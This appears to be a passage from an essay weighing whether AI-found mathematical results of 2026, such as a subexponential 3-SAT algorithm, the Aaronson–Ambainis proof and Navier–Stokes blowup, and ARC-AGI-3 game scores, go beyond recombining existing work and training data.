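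Anthropic's algorithm turns the problem into a sum over *K* tables of numbers, where every pair of tables shares a string of bits. For each setting of the strings, the algorithm has to multiply one entry from each table, and then it has to add up the products. Equivalently, each table can have its own copies of its strings, as long as the sum includes only the settings in which the copies match.

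If *a* and *b* are two copies of one bit, written as 1 or −1, then (1 + *ab*)/2 equals 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. This turns a test that links two tables into a sum of two terms in which *a* and *b* are separate factors. Doing this bit by bit saves no work, because each bit doubles the number of terms, just as trying both its values would.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm gets around this. The algorithm rewrites many tests at once as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation when calculated in its own order. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure on the result. Each level squares the number of tables and, with the best rewriting, divides the exponent by √2. After *t* levels, log *K* has been multiplied by 2^*t* and the exponent divided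 by √(2^*t*), which explains the √(log *n*) in the running time.

Majdoddin, who worked with Claude models, also asked whether this method is new or equivalent to an older one. With three tables or fewer, older methods can achieve everything it does. With four, it takes about *N*^3.93 steps, while the two older kinds of method need at least *N*⁴, where *N* is the number of possible settings of one string. So the method is new, although the gain at this size is small.

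Its ingredients are older. The four-table version uses the eight-square identity, an early nineteenth-century formula that turns the product of two sums of eight squares into another sum of eight squares. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including several on the octonions, the eight-dimensional number system behind that identity. It also cites a 2024 paper by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski that links the amount of computation needed to work with such tables to the difficulty of a well-known covering problem. Much of the material was therefore available for someone to combine, though the references don't show which works the model drew on.

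Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published another, an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They say the main ideas were their own, though they used ChatGPT extensively. The result may therefore have been provable with fairly ordinary tools, but it's much easier to find a short proof once you know the result is true.

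The conclusion also changes less of the surrounding theory than one might expect. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, if a weaker hypothesis from 1990 is true. This limited effect is weak evidence of how unusual the method was, since a small improvement can require an unfamiliar idea.

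### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about low-degree polynomials that take *n* bits and give a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is how much the output changes, on average, when that bit flips. They conjectured that if the output varies a fair amount, at least one bit has substantial influence. For example, no bit has much influence on the average of a million bits, but that average is nearly always close to ½, so it hardly varies and isn't a counterexample.

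The conjecture matters for quantum computing because a low-degree polynomial describes the output of any quantum algorithm that reads few bits. An ordinary computer can imitate the algorithm on most inputs by repeatedly finding an influential bit and reading it. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the theorem rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most researchers didn't expect to exist. An attempt to prove the conjecture in 2019 had turned out to be wrong.

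Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with its own research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, according to the company's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides the proof into four main steps. The first is a lemma about routing between opposite inputs, which leads to a more general routing lemma in the second. The third step uses the general lemma to get an inequality about pairs of inputs. The fourth uses that inequality to link influence to certificates, which are roughly sets of bits that are enough to settle the output.

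They relate these steps to existing mathematics. For example, they compare the certificate inequality with a conjecture by Lovett and Zhang, and the first lemma with Reimer's "butterfly lemma". Each step therefore resembles earlier work, although the chain as a whole apparently did not. The composition account would predict this, but experts drew these comparisons afterwards, and the model may have reached the steps another way.

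### The permanent and the determinant

For a square table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of his conjecture on 23 November 2026.

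Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that both proofs seem to use a difficult compression step, followed by diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalization in 1891 to show that no numbered list can contain every infinite string of 0s and 1s. A string that differs from the first string on the list in its first digit, from the second string in its second digit, and so on, cannot be on the list.

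Human researchers had spent years developing a different approach, Geometric Complexity Theory, to a closely related question. The AI proofs don't use it, so they are far from the specialists' main programme, although one step is close to something every student of the subject learns. Aaronson stresses that this is an early impression. In a post the next day, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he adds that understanding the recent solutions might take years, so experts may still change their minds about how new the methods are.

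### Navier–Stokes and earlier human work

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

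Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years using an outside force to construct blowups in related equations. Roughly speaking, their flows have layers at smaller and smaller scales, and each layer strengthens the next. If the first stage of this process takes one second and each later stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into two seconds.

In September, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed new results by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster in a post on his blog What's new, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. Tao wrote that they had built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, and that experts already expected blowup to be possible with or without a force. In *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the blog Quomodocumque, another mathematician added that Alpöge and Buckmaster went through many rounds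 with language models to get the details right. So mathematicians knew both the likely answer and a promising route to it before the AI proofs.

Buckmaster says that OpenAI heard about this work before it was published and then took up the method. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Even if OpenAI is right, its model had related human work to draw on, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public.

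On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without an outside force, which Tao covered in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The series went from simpler equations with a force to Navier–Stokes with a force, and then to Navier–Stokes without one. Each result was fairly close to the one before, but the last was far from the first.

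A similar complaint arose over quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI proved in October that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, accepted the proof but said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work it relied on. Their complaint is evidence that the proof was close to existing work. But credit is a poor measure of how close a proof is to existing work, because mathematicians give it to whoever had the founding idea, even if most of the difficulty lay in the rest of the proof.

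### Training data that outsiders can't search

Researchers searched Olmo 3's training data, but outsiders can't search the data used to train the models that found these proofs. Those data may include more than published papers, such as solutions a company paid mathematicians to write, users' conversations, or proofs by earlier models. A model trained on its predecessor's partial results could start much closer to an answer than the published literature suggests. If the training data included the closest published paper, the proof is no farther from those data than it is from that paper, and it could be much closer.

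Even with the training data, researchers would have to choose how to measure similarity to it. The papers on tables of numbers are close in topic to the 3-SAT algorithm, but none is a semantic duplicate, because none contains a solution that refutes the hypothesis.

The published proofs are also successes that the companies chose to announce. They are strong evidence that AI systems can produce results with no published counterpart, but they don't show whether success becomes rarer with distance from the training data. For that, we would also need to know which problems the models failed to solve and how far those were from the training data.

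### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules by trying things out. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which Chollet co-founded, introduced the games in March in *ARC-AGI-3*. At the time, people could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified. ARC Prize explained that this run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%. The weights were presumably the same in both runs, so the gap of almost 30 points probably came from the setup rather than from what the model had learned in training. If the adapted setup only helped the model keep track of its earlier moves,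 100% is the better estimate of its ability. If it included advice on how to play such games, some of the credit belongs to the people who designed it.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* warned in 2019 that developers can raise a system's skill at a task with enough training data, without making it any better at handling new tasks. It also distinguished situations new only to the system from those also new to its developers. After March, every developer knew what kind of game to expect. They could have built thousands of similar games and trained their models on them with reinforcement learning. Without the training records, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from such training.

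But a model wouldn't learn the rules of an unseen game by practising other games. It might learn from them to try each control, note what changes, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Using that procedure in a game with unfamiliar rules would fit the composition account. If the model instead relied on resemblance to games it had practised, its score should drop as the rules became less familiar. Researchers could check this by writing games that are equally hard for people but whose rules differ to varying degrees from those of the public examples.

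The rise also shows that inferring a permanent limit from a low score is risky. If GPT-6.2 Astra is still a transformer, as seems likely, the March scores reflected how developers had trained and used their models rather than a limit of transformers themselves.

### Many small steps with a check on each

In a game, the result of each move shows whether a guess about the rules was right. Checks like this can let a system achieve much more than its individual guesses would.

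Suppose a proof needs 30 steps and a model proposes the right next step one time in ten. Without checking, it would get the whole proof right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If a checker recognises each right step as soon as it appears, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 300 in all.

Each of those steps might resemble something in the training data. But with ten familiar moves available at each step, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. The interpolation account could therefore hold for each proposed step but not for the finished proof. Chollet's current view allows for this, because he now applies the original claim only to fixed networks that don't search or learn during the test.

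Real checkers are less helpful than the one in the example. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads anywhere useful. Running an algorithm can even be misleading. Majdoddin calculates that for problems with as many conditions as variables, Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm initially beat the best known methods only above roughly 2^33,858 conditions. Later improvements lowered this to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any test on a real computer would have suggested the algorithm was slower than existing ones, so only a mathematical argument could show it was worth pursuing.

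The proposals must also have been much better than chance. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for a combined 880,000 hours, and Anthropic's core algorithm took 14 million tokens to produce. Neither would be enough to get far in a blind search through 10³⁰ sequences. The models had to suggest promising steps partway through arguments that nobody had written before. This is hard to explain if they can only blend complete examples, and easier if they can recognise a familiar kind of step in a new argument.

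### Research tasks without an automatic check

Models do worse when no program can check their work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

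This fits the default claim that models usually rely on resemblance. But reusing an idea differs from blending examples. The 3-SAT algorithm also reused old ideas, in a new combination. Similarly, a model that relies on its first attempt might have found something better if it had kept searching.

The comparison with the proofs is also uneven. The companies' internal models worked on precise questions, sometimes with enormous amounts of computation, while Epoch's tasks came from the everyday work of a small organisation. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

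Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias limits how much extra attempts can help when a model has to choose the best of its own attempts. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean rejects an invalid proof regardless of how highly the model rates it.
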